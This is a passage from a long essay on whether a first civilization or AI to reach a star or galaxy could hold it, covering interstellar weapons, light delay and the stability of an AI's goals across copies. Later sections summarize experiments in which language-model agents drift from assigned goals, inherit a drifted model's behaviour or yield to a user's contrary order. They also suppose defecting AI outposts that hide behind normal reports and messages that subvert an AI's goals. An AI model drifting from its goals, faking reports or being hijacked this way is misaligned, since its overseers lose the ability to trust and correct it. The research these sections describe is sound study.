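Unpredictable movement protects the defender because the attacker doesn't know where to aim. Stars and planets follow predictable paths for millions of years, so anything tied to them is an easy target. But if a habitat changes its speed by one meter per second, after 5 million years it is 160 billion kilometers from where the attacker expected it, about 35 times Neptune's distance from the Sun. Millidge's defender therefore takes hydrogen out of its stars and distributes it as fuel among billions of habitats that change course at random. It treats anything in a fixed orbit as expendable. This makes the defender less efficient, since machines scattered over light years can't work together as fast as machines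 in one place.

Scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones, as the anonymous reviewer points out, but the heat only shows the attacker where each habitat was 2.5 million years ago. The reviewer also rightly objects to another of Millidge's ideas, sheltering behind a black hole. Gravity bends passing light inward, so much of the space behind the hole would be lit, some of it more brightly than if the hole weren't there.

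### Projectiles and invasion ships

Unlike a beam, a projectile can search for its target on the way and steer toward it. At 90% of light speed, each kilogram carries as much energy as 28 megatons of TNT, so the projectile needs no warhead. The defender has to see it coming and push it off course. Millidge expects deflecting it to take far less energy than launching it, since a slight sideways push is enough if applied early.

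The anonymous review calls this too optimistic. In its example, the defender has 4,000 seconds to make a million-tonne projectile miss a target 100 kilometers wide. That requires giving the projectile a sideways speed of 25 meters per second, which the review estimates would take about $10^{20}$ joules of laser energy. But the projectile carries $10^{26}$ joules, so even by this estimate, deflecting it takes about a millionth of the energy needed to launch it.

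The review also overestimates the defender's time by assuming that a projectile spotted one light hour away leaves 4,000 seconds. The image takes an hour to arrive, and by then the projectile is only 400 seconds from impact. A defender watching from the target would have to spot the projectile about 19 light hours away, over four times as far as Neptune, for its laser to have 4,000 seconds to work. Sensors placed farther out would help, but a cold, dark projectile may be very hard to see, and Millidge expects attackers to use decoys and to split their projectiles into swarms near the target. The defender has plenty of energy to spare, but it is unclear whether it can see and hit everything in time.

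Millidge considers invasion ships the weakest weapon because they have to slow down. A rocket brakes by firing its exhaust toward its destination, which he estimates could make the attack visible for thousands of years. A magnetic sail gives off heat as it brakes, which could also reveal the ships. When they arrive, the few machines face the defender's entire industry, with their own supplies millions of years away.

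This is convincing for a fleet but less so for a single self-replicating probe. The 30-gram payload in *Eternity in six hours* would have to shed about $3.5 \times 10^{15}$ joules to stop if it arrived at 90% of light speed. If a magnetic brake slowed it over a thousand years, it would give off an average of 110 kilowatts, about as much as a family car's engine. Millidge himself expects that a successful invasion would begin with small probes landing unnoticed in parts of the galaxy already damaged by bombardment. A probe would still have to mine and build after landing, which would give it away if the occupant watched every asteroid, but the galaxy would be much harder to defend if some asteroids went unwatched.

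He concludes that an equally matched attacker would lose more through conquest than it could gain. Rob Wiblin presented the analysis in 2026 for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization with a podcast, and inferred that "whoever grabs a galaxy first likely keeps it." He expects the land grab to last a few million years and borders to change little after that. He also repeats the microseconds error, although he correctly notes in the same passage that Earth's binding energy in joules is a thousandth of the beam's power in watts.

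One commenter replied that a civilization with a billion years' head start could send more projectiles than the defender could handle. The same commenter asked about wormholes, which would shorten the invader's supply lines but fall outside the physics that Millidge and Wiblin allow. Another compared the analysis with early ideas about flight. Designers pictured airplanes as stable boats in the sky, then found that they needed constant piloting. A list of weapons drawn up today is probably incomplete, though nobody can say whether the missing ones would help the invader or the defender.

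### How large the advantage might be

Stone guesses that between two stars with complete Dyson swarms, the balance is about 1 to 5 in the defender's favor, so a defender could hold off an attacker's entire output with a fifth of its own. Stone thinks the ratio could plausibly be 1 to 20. The reasons resemble Millidge's, with two additions. The defender can surround its star with debris that sets off incoming weapons early, and it can probably repair damage with fewer resources than the attacker needs to cause it. However, Stone doesn't calculate the ratio from these reasons. The energy needed to deflect a projectile would suggest a balance of a million to one, so Stone must be assuming that detection, surprise and beams remove most of that advantage.

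A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that space favors the defender in most respects at about 80%. The commenter argued that things in space are far away and take a lot of resources to reach in time, so whoever gets there first can protect them with a small share of its own resources. A major exception, the commenter said, is that the most efficient structures may be too big to dodge attacks. These are informed opinions, and none comes with a model that others could check.

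*Colder War*, an online essay, takes the opposite view of war between stars and compares it to the early Cold War. A first strike was tempting then because an attacker could hit everywhere at once, each hit was devastating, no defense worked, and the victim might not see the attack in time to retaliate. Beams meet all four conditions against planets and Dyson swarms, but not against an occupant that has scattered its machines. The essay adds that a neighbor might strike first out of fear, without wanting the territory, a motive that calculations of profit miss.

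The nearest thing to real evidence comes from satellites. Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance in orbit toward the defender. Losing a few of them matters little, which is also the reasoning behind Millidge's scattered habitats. But this evidence comes from a war on one planet between countries that could still launch replacements from the ground, so it only slightly supports claims about defending star systems.

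### Shorter distances

Millidge thinks the defender's advantage would be much smaller between neighboring stars than between galaxies, though it would still exist. The advantage shrinks as the delay between observing a target and hitting it gets shorter. Between the Sun and the nearest star, a beam hits 8.4 years after the light used to aim it left the target. A habitat that changes its speed by one meter per second moves 265,000 kilometers in that time, so only a lucky shot would hit it. Between the Sun and Neptune, the same change moves it only 29 kilometers, which the attacker can cover by making the beam slightly wider. A later arrival that establishes itself inside the occupant's system therefore removes most of the protection that distance provides.

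A Dyson swarm is harder to defend, because an attacker can illuminate the whole swarm without knowing where each collector is. The star's light spreads over a sphere, while a beam from one side has to cover only a disc of the same radius, which has a quarter of the area. A beam as powerful as the star would therefore hit the collectors with four times the intensity of their normal sunlight.

Suppose the attacker turns a third of its star's light into a beam, and the defender's swarm orbits a similar star at Mercury's distance. A black collector that radiates from both sides would heat up from about 260 to 380 degrees Celsius. That would stop today's solar cells from working but wouldn't melt metal. If the attacker did the same with 11 stars, the collector would reach about 790 degrees, well above the melting point of aluminum. The defender could turn the collectors edge-on to the beam, but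 would then lose power. Building farther out would also help, because the attacker would have to cover a larger disc and the collectors would start off cooler. At Earth's distance from the star, it would take nearly 80 stars to heat them to 790 degrees.

An equal neighbor could therefore disrupt a swarm but probably couldn't melt it, while a neighbor with a dozen stars could do serious damage without warning. Scattering everything would help, but taking a star apart is slow. Removing all the Sun's gas would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in more than 20 million years. Jupiter would be a quicker source of hydrogen, since taking it apart would use about 200 years of the Sun's full output. An occupant that had just finished its swarm would still have to wait centuries for the kind of safety Millidge describes.

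### The first decades of an outpost

Everything so far assumes that the occupant already has a large industry. Stone divides the history of a settled star into three stages. For roughly the first 20 years, spacecraft fight without protective debris or other serious defenses, and attackers have the advantage. The advantage shifts to defenders once a basic swarm exists. After at least another century, the occupant starts lifting gas from the star and can spread its energy sources far beyond the star.

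The earlier figures for deflecting projectiles give a rough check on the 20 years. If deflecting a million-tonne projectile takes $10^{20}$ joules, deflecting a one-tonne projectile takes $10^{14}$. One square kilometer of collectors at Mercury's distance from a Sun-like star produces three gigawatts, so an outpost would need about eight square kilometers to deflect a one-tonne projectile in 4,000 seconds. If it started with one square kilometer and its swarm doubled every eight months, as in the plan to dismantle Mercury, it would reach that size in two years.

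But a neighbor with a complete Dyson swarm could launch about half a million projectiles a second if half of the swarm's energy went into their motion. Deflecting them all would take less than a millionth of the power a complete swarm supplies, which a mature defender could easily spare. The outpost would need about 34 doublings, or 23 years, to reach that level. This roughly agrees with Stone, though the calculation assumes that the outpost sees every projectile, never misses, and can build lasers as fast as collectors.

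Before then, the outpost's best protection may be the delay before an attack can arrive. A neighbor 10 light years away sees the outpost's first collectors 10 years after they appear, and a projectile at 90% of light speed takes another 11 years to reach them. If the outpost started from a single square kilometer when that light left, it would have grown for 21 years by the time the projectile arrived. At 100 light years, it would have had more than two centuries. However, a neighbor who expected the settlers could launch projectiles early enough to arrive just after the landing.

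A later arrival that is already on its way is more dangerous. Stone finds it hard to imagine that one settler would reach a star more than a few years before the next, and after three years the first would have only about 23 times the industry it started with. A newcomer that brought 30 times as much equipment as the first did would be stronger on the day it landed.

### Stronger arrivals and newer weapons

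Millidge's argument assumes two equal civilizations, and there is no reason to expect a first occupant and a later arrival to be equal, so the result doesn't show that first occupants keep what they hold. The anonymous review is right to object to the assumption, but it is too harsh in calling the argument circular, because a contest between equals could still have favored the attacker.

If Stone's ratio of 1 to 5 is right, an attacker with five times the defender's resources is evenly matched with it, and one with 20 times is likely to win. An occupant with one star could therefore lose it to a neighbor with 20, even though space favors the defender. Whoever collects the most stars early could take the rest from smaller owners. In that case, arriving first at a particular star would matter much less than having a large, well-connected territory nearby.

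Distance limits how much of this strength an attacker can use. A civilization with a thousand stars spread over hundreds of light years can't concentrate its fire quickly, because its orders take centuries to cross the territory. It could schedule an attack centuries in advance, but by the time of the attack, the information used to plan it would be even older than the orders. The calculations also leave out the attacker's other neighbors, who might take advantage if the war used up its defenses.

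A later arrival would be harder to keep out if it had better technology. A group that leaves later may have faster ships and weapons that the occupant's designers never thought of. This could easily happen in the first centuries of settlement, when a few decades of research might separate two fleets, but not in Millidge's war, where both sides have finished developing new technology.

Light delay gives the occupant an answer, because designs travel by radio. Suppose that a rival fleet leaves Earth with a new weapon, and the occupant has friends on Earth who know how to counter it. They can send the plans as the fleet leaves. The plans reach the occupant before the fleet does, by the same margin as the warning of a projectile. If the occupant needs $B$ years to build the new defenses, the message comes soon enough for any star farther away than

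$$\frac{Bv}{1-v}$$

light years. For defenses that take 10 years to build, that is 90 light years if the fleet travels at 90% of light speed and 990 light years at 99%. Closer stars would have to rely on plans sent before the fleet left. The fleet can receive new plans on the way too, but it has no mines or factories to build them with. Over long distances, a fleet therefore arrives with older hardware than the occupant could have built.

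The occupant can use this advantage only if it already has an industry, and its allies must be about as advanced as the rival and know what the rival is bringing. A rival that controlled the solar system could cut off their messages or send false ones. The advantage therefore mostly helps an established outpost whose home hasn't fallen to the attacker.

### Attackers who don't want the region

Conquest takes a lot of resources, largely because the attacker has to deliver working machines and keep them running. An attacker that only wants to destroy doesn't have to do either. Wiblin names ideology as a possible motive, though he thinks such an attacker could often get what it wanted with fewer resources by negotiating. Millidge's argument about profit doesn't apply to an attacker that only wants to destroy, but hidden or moving machines would be no easier for it to find.

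The attacker would also have to keep up the bombardment, because destroying a swarm leaves its metal in orbit, where any surviving habitat can use it to build another. If melting the collectors around one star takes the energy of 11 stars, an attacker with an equal galaxy could keep bombarding at most one in 11 of the defender's stars, and only by using all its own stars' energy for the attack. The defender would lose a great deal but could still hold most of its territory.

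Living things are more vulnerable than machines, and Stone notes that spreading radiation over a wide area might be enough to kill people. If their machines survived, they would still occupy the star, though perhaps with no people left to serve. The commenter who gave the 80% estimate also asks whether an attacker could make a star explode, which nobody has shown how to do. According to *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection*, a supernova is deadly within about 25 to 50 light years, so a few could devastate a cluster of settled planets but not a galaxy.

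Vacuum decay would be far worse. In some theories, empty space is not in its most stable state, and a violent enough event could tip a small region into a more stable one. That region would grow at nearly the speed of light, and the altered laws of physics inside it would destroy every atom it reached. No defender could see it coming or stop it, and only places beyond the reachability horizon would be safe.

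Nobody knows whether vacuum decay can happen, or whether anyone could cause it. The same commenter puts the chance that someone could cause it at about 40%, based on what better-informed people have said. Stone considers a wider group of dangers that includes vacuum decay, and gives a 20% to 70% chance, depending on the day, that they are real and could destroy a galactic civilization. The commenter leaves vacuum decay out of the balance between attack and defense because nobody gains resources from it. That makes sense when asking who would win a region, but vacuum decay would still end anyone's control of the region by destroying it.

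An occupant might deter a later arrival by threatening to trigger vacuum decay if invaded. This resembles Sandberg's suggestion that owners could destroy what they hold to deny it to an invader, except that vacuum decay would also destroy the invader's home. The threat could work against an attacker that wants to use the universe, unless the attacker doubts that the occupant would destroy everything over the loss of one star. It would not deter an attacker that wants the universe destroyed.

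If triggering vacuum decay takes only one star's energy, a small newcomer could also threaten to do it, and demand a share of a galaxy from a much larger owner. More owners would also mean more chances for someone to carry out the threat. In one of Stone's examples, a billion stars each have a one in a million chance of having an occupant that causes such a disaster. The chance that at least one occupant does is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{10^9}$, which is almost exactly 1. The calculation assumes that the owners act independently, so it wouldn't apply to a galaxy full of identical AIs that all refused to do it.

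### Hostile messages

An attacker could also use a message, which travels at light speed, gives no warning and takes very little energy to send. If the message contained a program that took over the occupant's computers, or an argument that changed its AI's goals, the sender could gain control of a region without moving any matter into it. Stone lists dangerous information among the threats to a galactic civilization and doubts that anyone could prove that no such information exists, perhaps even with superintelligent help.

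Millidge mostly leaves such attacks out. He suspects that computer security favors the defender in the long run, because encrypting data is much easier than breaking the encryption. He also assumes that each side is a fairly unified AI that corrects its own errors, which would leave few weaknesses for hostile ideas to exploit. His case for leaving these attacks out depends heavily on that assumption, because an AI that couldn't be talked into anything would be immune to hostile ideas by definition.

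An occupant could protect itself from strangers' radio messages by discarding any that lacked a secret code its probe had carried from home, since a message does nothing unless a computer receives it and acts on it. But a code only shows who sent a message, and the sender may have changed sides or lost control of the transmitter. The occupant could also test any new designs it receives on isolated machines first. How well this works depends on how much more capable the sender is than the machine doing the checking, and nobody has good evidence about how well it would work with AIs far more capable than today's.

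The safest policy is to accept no instructions at all, but an outpost that did this would also give up new designs that protect against better-equipped fleets. A distant outpost might reasonably accept instructions from home while technology is advancing quickly and stop once it has matured. A nearby outpost would have less to gain from accepting them in wartime, because a message sent when a fleet leaves would arrive only shortly before the fleet.

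### How long a lead an occupant needs

The necessary lead depends on what the occupant must keep out. The table gives rough figures for two rates of growth, using the assumptions above. The first row is based on the assumption that an occupant needs 10 times a newcomer's industry to shut it out, since distance gives little protection inside one system. The fourth row uses Stone's ratio of 1 to 5, so the occupant needs 20 stars. At the density of stars near the Sun, these lie within about 11 light years. The figures include travel time at a tenth of light speed.

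| Threat | What the occupant needs | Lead if industry doubles every 8 months | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equal probe landing in the same system | 10 times its industry | 2 years | 17 years |
| Projectiles from one mature neighboring star | enough lasers to deflect them | 23 years | 170 years |
| Beams from one mature neighboring star | a complete swarm | 37 years | 275 years |
| A neighbor with 100 stars | 20 stars | 150 years | 380 years |
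| A mature civilization in another galaxy | most of its own galaxy | about 1 million years | about 1 million years |

These figures assume that the two sides have equal technology and that the occupant starts with a square kilometer of collectors. A larger landing party would need less time, while heat, missing materials or trouble building computers could add decades. No lead in the table would protect the occupant from an unfamiliar weapon that it can't counter.

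Rivals from the same planet might arrive too close together for the first to keep out the second. A group that leaves Earth one year before another at the same speed reaches every star one year earlier. If its industry doubles every eight months, it will have less than three times its starting industry when the second group lands, and the second group may be backed by the Sun's energy. A 50-year gap would be long enough for the first three rows of the table at the faster growth rate, but only for the first row at the slower one.

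A faster fleet's lead grows with distance. If two fleets leave together at 99% and 90% of light speed, the faster one arrives five months ahead at the nearest star, 10 years ahead at 100 light years and 1,000 years ahead at 10,000 light years. The first occupant would therefore find the stars nearest home the hardest to hold and most of the Galaxy much easier.

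## Whether one controller could stay the same across light years

A controller that keeps every outsider away can still lose its territory, because its own outposts may stop sharing its goals. A ruler on Earth handles disobedience with orders and punishment, but between stars both would arrive years late. The controller could instead send each outpost a copy of itself. The case for this rests on argument and calculation, since the only relevant experiments involve present-day AI agents on short tasks.

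### Ruling by orders

The table gives the shortest possible wait between sending a question by radio and getting an answer.

| Distance | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|
| Earth to Mars | 6 to 44 minutes |
| Earth to Neptune | 8 hours |
| Earth to Alpha Centauri | 8.7 years |
| 100 light years | 200 years |
| Across the Milky Way | 200,000 years |
| Milky Way to Andromeda | 5 million years |

The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* argues that even Mars is far enough away to change how government works. A habitat can't pause its life support while officials on Earth decide what to do, so every outpost needs some authority of its own. The essay predicts many centers of power and no capital. Its precedents include the Hanseatic League, a group of merchant cities held together by trade and mutual protection without an emperor, and the Dutch East India Company, which ran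 something close to a state overseas.

The problem of communication delay seems overstated for Mars. European powers governed colonies for centuries by letters that took months to arrive, and a reply from Mars takes less than an hour. Delay forces a ruler to delegate emergencies, but the ruler can still set taxes or replace a governor. The difficulty of control depends on how much can change before an order arrives. If an outpost at Alpha Centauri doubled its industry every eight months, it would grow about 9,000-fold between an event there and the arrival of an order responding to it.

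Punishment would be even slower, since a projectile from home could not hit a rebelling outpost 10 light years away until about 21 years after the rebellion. The rebels would also have the defender's advantage, because a star system that is hard for outsiders to take is equally hard for its own distant government to retake. The second premise of the first-mover argument therefore makes the third less likely to hold wherever rule depends on orders from home.

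### Ruling by identical copies

Two branches of a bank with the same rulebook will refuse the same loan without consulting each other. AI could make decisions much more consistent than this, because its makers could copy both the rulebook and the system that interprets it. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, bases its case for very stable institutions on this idea. MacAskill restates the argument in Forethought's essay on path-dependence, using the example of a world government that wants to preserve a constitution forever. The argument has four steps.

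1. The government stores the goal. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and wants to enforce it, then saves the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A complicated set of values becomes a computer file.
2. It keeps copies of the file in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all, and repairs damaged copies from good ones.
3. It checks later versions against the original. The AGIs that do the daily work will learn, and their weights will change, so the government reloads the original from time to time to test whether they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what the US Constitution means.
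4. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement. All police and military machines obey the constitution, look out for anyone building machines that don't, and refer unclear cases to the AGI.

None of these steps requires a message from another star, so a probe could carry the whole arrangement. Copies could even coordinate without communicating. If two outposts detected the same unclaimed star, each could predict what the other would do, because both would be running the same program. They would still make different decisions when they had different information, but they would work toward the same result.

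Copying a controller keeps control unified only if its goal doesn't refer to whoever holds it. Copies of an AI that wants a constitution enforced, for example, all want the same thing. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate him in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. But Stalin wanted to be in charge himself, and presumably each copy would too, which would make them rivals. A copy stationed four light years away would have little reason to keep taking orders from Moscow.

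### What a majority vote can correct

Suppose an outpost stores three copies of its goal and compares them once a century. Each copy has a 1% chance of having gone wrong since the last check, independently of the others. A majority vote gives the wrong answer only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 = 0.000298$$

or about 0.03%. This is pessimistic, because it assumes that two bad copies agree with each other, and random damage would rarely produce the same wrong file twice. After each vote the outpost overwrites the bad copy, so it starts the next century with three good ones.

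| Copies | Chance of a wrong vote | No wrong vote in a million years | No wrong vote in a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 5% | practically 0 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 91% | practically 0 |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 99.7% | 3% |
| 11 | 0.00000004% | practically 100% | 99.6% |

Three copies of a stored goal would probably fail within a million years, but 11 would very probably last a billion, and the eight extra copies take up few resources. All of them can sit in the same star system, where a vote among them takes hours at most, so light delay between stars doesn't hinder this kind of repair. Nobody has yet kept a digital file for even a century, but random damage to a stored goal looks like a problem engineers could solve.

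The figures in the table hold only if the copies fail independently. Suppose each century also brings a one in a million chance of something that damages every copy in the same way, such as a fault in the program that compares them. Extra copies wouldn't protect against such an event. The goal would have a 99% chance of avoiding one for a million years, but only about a 0.005% chance of avoiding one for a billion.

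### What a vote cannot correct

An AI with a perfect copy of its constitution can still misread it when circumstances change. Suppose the constitution tells it to protect the inhabitants of a star system and give each of them one vote. Five thousand years later, some inhabitants have merged their minds, and others make a million copies of themselves before every election. Comparing copies of the constitution won't help, because the text has no errors. The AI can reload its original version and ask it how to apply the rule, but the original knows nothing about the last 5,000 years and can only learn about them from the systems it is supposed to check. Two outposts might describe similar cases differently and get opposite rulings from identical originals. If they were at opposite ends of the Galaxy, each would hear of the other's ruling 100,000 years later, after basing many other laws on its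 own ruling.

An AI whose weights never change can't drift, but it also can't learn to deal with a rival's new weapon. One that keeps learning will eventually know far more than the original, which would then struggle to audit it. MacAskill expects the upheavals caused by new technology to end once there is nothing left to invent. If so, the danger from learning would be greatest in the first centuries, when outposts would also have the most to learn about their rivals.

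Identical copies share every flaw in the original. If its makers described the goal badly, all 11 copies will vote for the bad description. An argument or malicious software that subverted one outpost could also subvert every other outpost it reached. The makers could guard against this by using several AIs of different designs as checkers, but those AIs would be more likely to disagree about what the constitution means.

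The AI might also change the goal on purpose, perhaps because it concluded that its founders were wrong. MacAskill expects people and AIs to become able to choose their own preferences precisely, and he points out that some preferences are self-protecting. For example, someone might choose to want to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep that desire. Founders who built an AI this way would prevent it from revising the goal, but also from correcting their mistakes. If they allowed amendments, somebody would have to approve them, and a vote organized from one edge of the Galaxy would take 200,000 years. Outposts that didn't want to wait would amend their own copies, and there would soon be many different versions of the goal.

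### How far settlements would drift apart

Isolated populations on Earth develop different languages and, given long enough, become different species. According to The Space Review, settlements in space would probably diverge in a similar way, with systems that can't work together drifting apart. Distant outposts that began with the same goals might become rivals, even if no outsider ever reached them.

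An expanding AI might need very few generations, which weakens the comparison with living things. In the model that fits Ellery's figures, probes fill the Galaxy in 24 generations, and the average probe is 16 rounds of copying from the original. If one copying in a million changed the goal undetected, about 4.5 million of the 280 billion probes (0.0016%) would end up with altered goals.

Natural selection would have little time to favor probes with altered goals. By the tenth generation there would be only about 59,000 probes, and a 6% chance that at least one had an altered goal. If one did, and its line then made three copies per generation while the others made two, that line would still end up with only about 0.1% of the Galaxy. Shorter hops would mean more generations and more opportunity for selection, but a designer worried about drift could choose longer ones.

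Drift after arrival is harder to limit because it has billions of years to happen. If 100 billion stars were settled, and the AI at each had a one in a billion chance per century of permanently abandoning its original goals, about 100 AIs would defect every century. After a billion years, about a billion would have defected, and 99% would still follow the original goals. If the chance were one in 10 million per century, only 37% would. Nobody knows which of these chances is closer to the truth, or whether either is close.

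In the first case, the first arrival's goals would still govern nearly the whole Galaxy, provided that the defectors couldn't take their neighbors' stars. The loyal outposts might win back some of the lost stars, since outposts at 20 stars could probably defeat an outpost at one if Stone's ratio is right. But they would have to notice the defection first, and a defector would have good reason to keep sending normal reports. A shared flaw that made outposts at thousands of neighboring stars defect at once would be a greater threat to the first arrival's control.

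### Fast minds and scattered ones

Scattering machines over light years, as Millidge's defender does, gives the best protection against attack, but it makes their thinking slower and less powerful and makes it harder for the occupant to remain a single mind. Even at the speed of light, parts of a mind that exchange a question and answer 10 times a second can be at most 15,000 kilometers apart, slightly more than the width of Earth. An exchange takes 13 minutes between opposite sides of a Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance, and two years between habitats a light year apart. A scattered occupant is therefore closer to a population of separate minds than to one large mind.

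Millidge adds that the occupant can't wait for danger to appear before spreading out, because a beam arrives without warning. It has to choose in advance between a dense capital, which can think quickly but makes a good target, and scattered habitats, which are safe but slow. Billions of habitats would also mean billions of places where goals could drift, each with its own stored constitution and checker. Storing the constitutions would be easy, but a small habitat might not be able to hold a checker capable of understanding what the largest minds were doing.

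Since his calculations assume a unified AI on each side, they aren't evidence that a scattered civilization would stay unified.

### Sending new instructions

MacAskill suggests that probes could build arrays of radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions, which might include better designs or a change of goals. Even with excellent telescopes, a probe would still have to decide whether an instruction is genuine and whether to follow it.

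Existing cryptography can help probes check that an instruction is genuine. Home can sign its messages with a secret key and give every probe a matching public key, which the probes can use to check signatures but not to produce them. An enemy who captured a probe and took it apart still couldn't forge orders to the others. But over 100,000 years someone might learn to break the method, and large quantum computers would break many of the signature schemes in use today.

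Controllers at home could hardly force a distant probe to obey. The Space Review suggests that future embargoes might rely on expired access keys instead of naval patrols, with equipment that stops working unless its supplier renews permission. That could work for a Mars base that imports its electronics, but a self-replicating probe makes its own and could leave out the access check. If it kept the check, its outpost would shut down whenever it heard nothing from home for too long, perhaps because home no longer existed. The makers would therefore have to build obedience into the probe's goals before launch.

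Who controls the region depends on how obedient the makers build the probe to be. If it carries out any order with a valid signature, whoever holds the key at home controls the region. A coup there could transfer the first mover's entire territory to someone else, with the new orders spreading at the speed of light. The makers could instead have the probe check with the original AGI whether each order fits the constitution. Stolen keys would then be much less dangerous, but the probe would do only what it was already willing to do, and messages from home would be closer to advice than to commands.

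Possible compromises include requiring signatures from several independent keyholders, or accepting new technical designs but no new goals. Under any of them, a controller at home still couldn't check whether probes in the most distant galaxies had obeyed, because no reply from there could ever get back.

### Whether today's AI agents keep a goal

Researchers have begun to measure goal drift, the tendency of an AI agent to depart from its assigned goal during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent had written instructions either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news reports and stakeholder emails that favored the other goal, though none contained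 an order to switch. The researchers ran each test with 20 different random settings.

The drift score measures how far the share of the budget that went into the right stocks fell below the share in a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With emissions as the goal, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Drift fell significantly when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal." The best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, but every model drifted in some tests.

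The researchers also told agents to pursue the other goal temporarily, as a means to the real one, and then switch back. The longer an agent had spent on the temporary goal, the more it drifted afterwards. An outpost that spent its first 10,000 years arming itself for some later purpose would be in a similar position. The analogy is loose, but Arike and colleagues designed this test as an early check for AIs that come to treat a means as an end.

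Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test on newer models, with 10 runs per experiment and more explicit instructions. All the newer models held the profit goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave each newer model the record of a run in which an older model, GPT-4o mini, had drifted, and had the newer model continue for 10 more steps. The newer model's instructions still stated the correct goal. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

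This matters for the plan to reload an original AGI and have it inspect its successors. The reloaded AGI would be in a similar position to the models in the takeover test, with the right goal and a long record left by a system that might have drifted. Some of those models adopted the drift they should have corrected. Others recognized the right goal but didn't fully act on it. In a version with a temporary goal, they put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

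Two further experiments by Menon and colleagues resemble the problem of sending instructions to a probe. In one, they rewrote an agent's instructions after 15 steps to give it the opposite goal. Models from OpenAI and Google switched reliably, while Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. In the other, the instructions stayed the same, but a message from an ordinary user told the agent to pursue the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini ignored the user in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually gave in. A probe would need to accept genuine changes and reject false ones. The two GPT-5 models did both in these experiments, while the standard Claude model did neither.

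GPT-5-mini reliably returned to its goal after a takeover only when its instructions made explicit that the whole budget included stocks it already held. With vaguer wording, it often failed to do so. If ambiguity about a budget can cause this within 10 steps, an AI would have many more opportunities to misread a constitution meant to last a million years.

These experiments provide very little evidence about such periods. Thirty quarters is only seven and a half years, even in simulated time. The models' goals were instructions in a prompt and their weights stayed fixed during each run, so the tests don't cover drift through learning. Newer, more capable models from the same developers may do better.

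Even a perfect score would be weak evidence, because an agent with a 26% chance of drifting in any one run would still get through 10 runs without drifting about one time in 20. For an occupant to have an even chance of keeping control for a billion years, its risk of losing control would have to be about one in 14 million per century. To establish a rate that low with the usual 95% confidence, researchers would need about 42 million centuries of operation without a failure. They could run 42 million copies for one century each, but those runs would miss any fault that takes 10,000 years to appear.

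## What happens where separately started expansions meet

Most of the rivals considered so far come from the same planet and start within decades of each other. Civilizations on different planets could start millions or billions of years apart, and the later one might not know about the earlier one until its machines arrived. Here, a civilization can be a species, an AI system it built, or both. Nobody has observed a civilization spreading through space, so the evidence comes from geometry, simulation and guesswork about why we see no signs of any others.

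### Where the border falls

Suppose two civilizations spread in all directions at the same fraction $v$ of light speed. Their homes are $D$ light years apart, and one starts $T$ years before the other. When the later one starts, the earlier one has already spread $vT$ light years. After that both advance equally fast, so they split the remaining gap in half. On the line between their homes, they meet at a distance of

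$$vT + \frac{D - vT}{2} = \frac{D + vT}{2}$$

light years from the earlier home. This works only if $D$ is greater than $vT$. Otherwise the earlier civilization reaches the later one's home before the later one has started.

If two civilizations start a billion light years apart and both expand at half the speed of light, a head start of 100 million years gives the earlier one only 52.5% of the line between them. It has covered 50 million light years when the later one starts, and they meet 525 million light years from the earlier one's home.

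If two homes in the same galaxy are 10,000 light years apart, and the earlier civilization has a head start of 100,000 years and expands at a tenth of light speed, then $vT$ is 10,000 light years, exactly the distance between the homes. The earlier civilization arrives just as the later one would have launched its first probe, so the later one has no time to expand unopposed. This head start is only a hundred-thousandth of the Galaxy's age.

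The first-mover argument is therefore much stronger within a galaxy than between distant galaxies. In the billion-light-year example, the earlier civilization would need a billion-year head start to get 75% of the line, and a two-billion-year head start to get all of it.

Away from the line, the border is every point that both civilizations reach at the same moment. These points are $vT$ light years farther from the earlier home than from the later one, so they form a hyperboloid, a surface that curves around the later home. In a universe that didn't expand, the later civilization's share of all space would approach its share of the line, or 47.5% in the first example. In an expanding universe, the border keeps the same shape if all distances are present-day distances and $vT$ is replaced by the distance the earlier civilization covers before the later one starts.

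Speed can matter more than a head start. If the later civilization in the first example travels at 90% of light speed instead of 50%, it gets 61% of the line. The earlier, slower civilization would need a head start of about 440 million years to get half.

Near the border, the two expansions arrive almost together, so neither has long to prepare its defenses. By the earlier estimate, an occupant needs roughly a million years to fill enough of its galaxy to hold off a mature civilization in another. If both expand at half the speed of light, the first to arrive at any point on the line between their origins has at least that long, except within 250,000 light years of the border. Large galaxies are usually millions of light years apart, so the two expansions would rarely contest one.

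### Seeing a neighbor too late

In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2017) applied this geometry to a civilization that is about to expand when it sees another, very far away, just beginning to expand. Both travel at the same speed, and as in his 2015 model, whichever reaches a galaxy first keeps all of it.

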